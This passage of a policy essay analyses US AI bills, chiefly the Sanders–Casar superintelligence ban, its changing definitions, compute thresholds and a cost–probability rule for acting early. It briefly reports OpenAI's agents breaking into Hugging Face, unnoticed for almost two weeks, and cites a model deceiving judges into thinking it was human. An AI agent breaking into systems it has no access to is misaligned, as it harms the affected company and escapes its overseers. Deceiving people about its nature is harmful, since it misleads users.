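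The people Townhall cites have interests too. It cites Jensen Huang as someone who sees the talk of danger as marketing. Two days after the piece appeared, Huang declared that AGI had arrived, in a post that also promised more of his company's chips. Townhall also cites the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. That break-in did happen, although some talk about AI's dangers may be marketing.

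Sanders accuses technology billionaires of pursuing AI to get richer and more powerful, but he also quotes their warnings as evidence. This is slightly awkward but consistent, since greedy people can give accurate warnings. He should still be as willing to test their predictions about jobs as their promises about safety.

### When a law has to define superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would give disagreements about what AGI means legal consequences, including prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports similar efforts in Britain.

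Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, covered any AI system that could match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill they introduced on 23 September, matching people was no longer enough, and the system had to exceed them in most areas. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering most "domains or tasks". Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however general it is.

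Two other definitions help show how much the wording matters. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley whose definition adds conditions about autonomy and self-modification. CBS News quotes a far stricter definition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence.

| Definition | Standard | Range | Do the best current models qualify? |
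| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | Match or exceed people | A broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
| Their bill, 23 September | Exceed people | Most domains or tasks | Debatable |
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | Match or exceed people, act autonomously and be able to modify itself | Most domains or tasks | Debatable |
| Future of Life Institute petition | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |

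The first definition probably covers models that have been on sale for months. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval's comparisons, which span 44 occupations, a broad range in the ordinary sense. Townhall claims that the definition could even cover the software in basic computers and smartphones. This seems exaggerated, because a spreadsheet that beats people at arithmetic still can't do most other mental work.

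The second definition is harder to apply. One approach is to use the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, where "most" would mean at least six. The best models clearly exceed a typical adult in three: general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make on-the-spot reasoning a plausible fourth. Vision and lasting memory look weak, and the evidence on the other domains is thin or old, so the models probably fall short by this count. If someone counted tasks instead, the same models might meet the definition on a list made up mostly of office work. However, GDPval's 83% includes ties, in which the model matched people but did not exceed them.

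Neither version specifies which people to compare the system with, so the definition lacks what Aguilera Briones calls a reference standard. Astra might exceed the average adult in many domains but the best expert in only a few.

The change in wording also affects which systems would be banned. Almost everyone would call a machine AGI if it were exactly as good as an ordinary adult at everything, even if it were better at nothing. The September summary would have banned that machine, but it would be legal under the first part of the bill's definition. The bill would ban a system that beat people in six domains and was useless in the other four, although that system would badly fail a breadth test of AGI.

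**Precursor traits.** The bill may affect current models more through a separate provision, which prohibits systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier models that companies are developing now.

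That reading is plausible, but it depends on whether a system must automate all of the research or only part of it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, so they automate part of the work but not all of it. According to Roll Call, the traits also include the capacity to deceive humans. If "deceive" has its ordinary meaning, GPT-4.5 showed this capacity when it persuaded most judges that it was a person, and ELIZA showed it when it occasionally persuaded people of the same thing.

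Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* makes the milder claim that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is compatible with Reason's argument, because many small or old chatbots would be unaffected even if the law covered the leading models.

The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department would inspect advanced models, approve their release and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its head would sit in the president's cabinet, so a new administration could decide differently about a borderline system. In a criminal case, a court would presumably have to decide whether a system met the definition and whether the defendant had been reckless about it.

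A prosecutor in such a trial might tell the jury that the model's customers had laid off thousands of people and that many users were in love with it. The defence could point out that cheap, narrow systems have also led to layoffs and had users fall in love with them. The jury would learn much more from the kind of comparison with ordinary adults that Burnell and colleagues propose.

The bill is far from being tested in court, since both the House and Senate versions are still in committee, according to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill would not have to define superintelligence, but it would need a better definition of automated research than the current bill provides.

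### Rules that don't depend on AGI

Many rules for AI depend on facts that are easier to establish than whether a system has general intelligence.

| Rule | What someone has to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on superintelligence | Whether the system exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Pause on advanced AI, in the same bill | Whether training took at least 10²⁵ operations |
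| GUARD Act | Whether the product is an AI companion and the user is a minor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Whether the developer is large enough and whether a critical safety incident has occurred |

The GUARD Act, whose sponsors include Republican Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, is a proposed federal law on companion chatbots. According to Reader Supported News, it would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and make the companions disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Evidence about attachment is sensible to use here, because studies of lonely users can show whether the chatbots do harm, and the rule would apply however intelligent the chatbot is. Lawmakers still have to define a companion, which won't be easy when some people confide in ChatGPT after first using it for medical advice. But the definition depends on how companies design and sell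 a product, and regulators have experience with such questions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires incident reports within 15 days. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, which covers the largest models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability.

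At the federal level, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office uses similar terms, such as "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

An accountant can check a company's revenue, and investigators can usually establish whether an incident happened. These rules have gaps, though. A small company could build something dangerous, and a reporting deadline is of little use until the company notices the problem. OpenAI needed almost two weeks to notice what its agents were doing.

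The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill instead uses computing power to determine which models are covered. Huang has said that Astra trained on 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, the training run would have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A developer would almost certainly know whether such a model was covered. But the threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, because a huge weather model could exceed it and a small, efficient language model might not. The bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

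Hawley's bill combines the two approaches. It defines superintelligence, but its penalties don't depend on that definition. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text reproduced on Congress.wiki. They would have to let testers examine a model even if the testers disagreed about whether it was superintelligent.

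### Acting before there is proof

People who want restrictions now can object that waiting for careful evidence is too risky. If a dangerous system could appear suddenly, a government that waits for proof of AGI may get it only when the disaster happens. Some people, including Brockman, expect everyone to recognise AGI's arrival only in hindsight, which would be too late for a law meant to prevent it.

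The most detailed version of this worry concerns automated AI research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper by Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. AI systems could help build better successors, which would speed up the research further. Since developers can run many copies of a system at once, full automation might add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models. Years of progress could then take months. The researchers acknowledge that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration.

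Their objection to waiting is sound as far as it goes. How sure someone should be before acting depends on the costs, and it can be much less than the certainty needed to say that AGI exists. A simple rule is to act when:

p × L × r > C

- p is the probability that a dangerous system arrives before the government could otherwise respond.
- L is the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared.
- r is the share of that loss that the policy would prevent.
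- C is the cost of the policy, including useful technology that people would have to do without.

Suppose a ban would cost 5 units, the loss would be 200 units and the ban would prevent half of it. The ban is then worthwhile if p is above 5%. If other countries carried on and the ban prevented only a twentieth of the loss, p would have to be above 50%. This is why so much of the argument between Trump and Sanders is about China. A less costly measure can be worthwhile at a lower probability even if it prevents less of the loss. A reporting rule that cost 0.2 units and prevented a twentieth of the loss would be worthwhile if p were above 2%.

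A low threshold for action doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Someone who puts p at 2% should oppose the ban with the 5% threshold. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, like the layoffs in the earlier example, would raise her estimate only to about 2.4%, so she should still oppose the ban. An observation with a ratio of 9 would raise it to about 16% and should change her mind. Someone who began at 20% should already support the ban, even without the layoffs. The rule can also be abused, because a big enough imagined loss will justify almost anything, so the figures for L and r need evidence as much as p does.

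Governments can also prepare for automated research without first deciding whether to ban it. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Hinton and his co-authors want auditors inside the leading companies and emergency plans in place before any acceleration begins. They would also make companies report how much of their research AI does. At Anthropic, the share of research that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A legislature could decide in advance what share would trigger stricter rules, without anyone having to agree that the systems doing the research were AGI.
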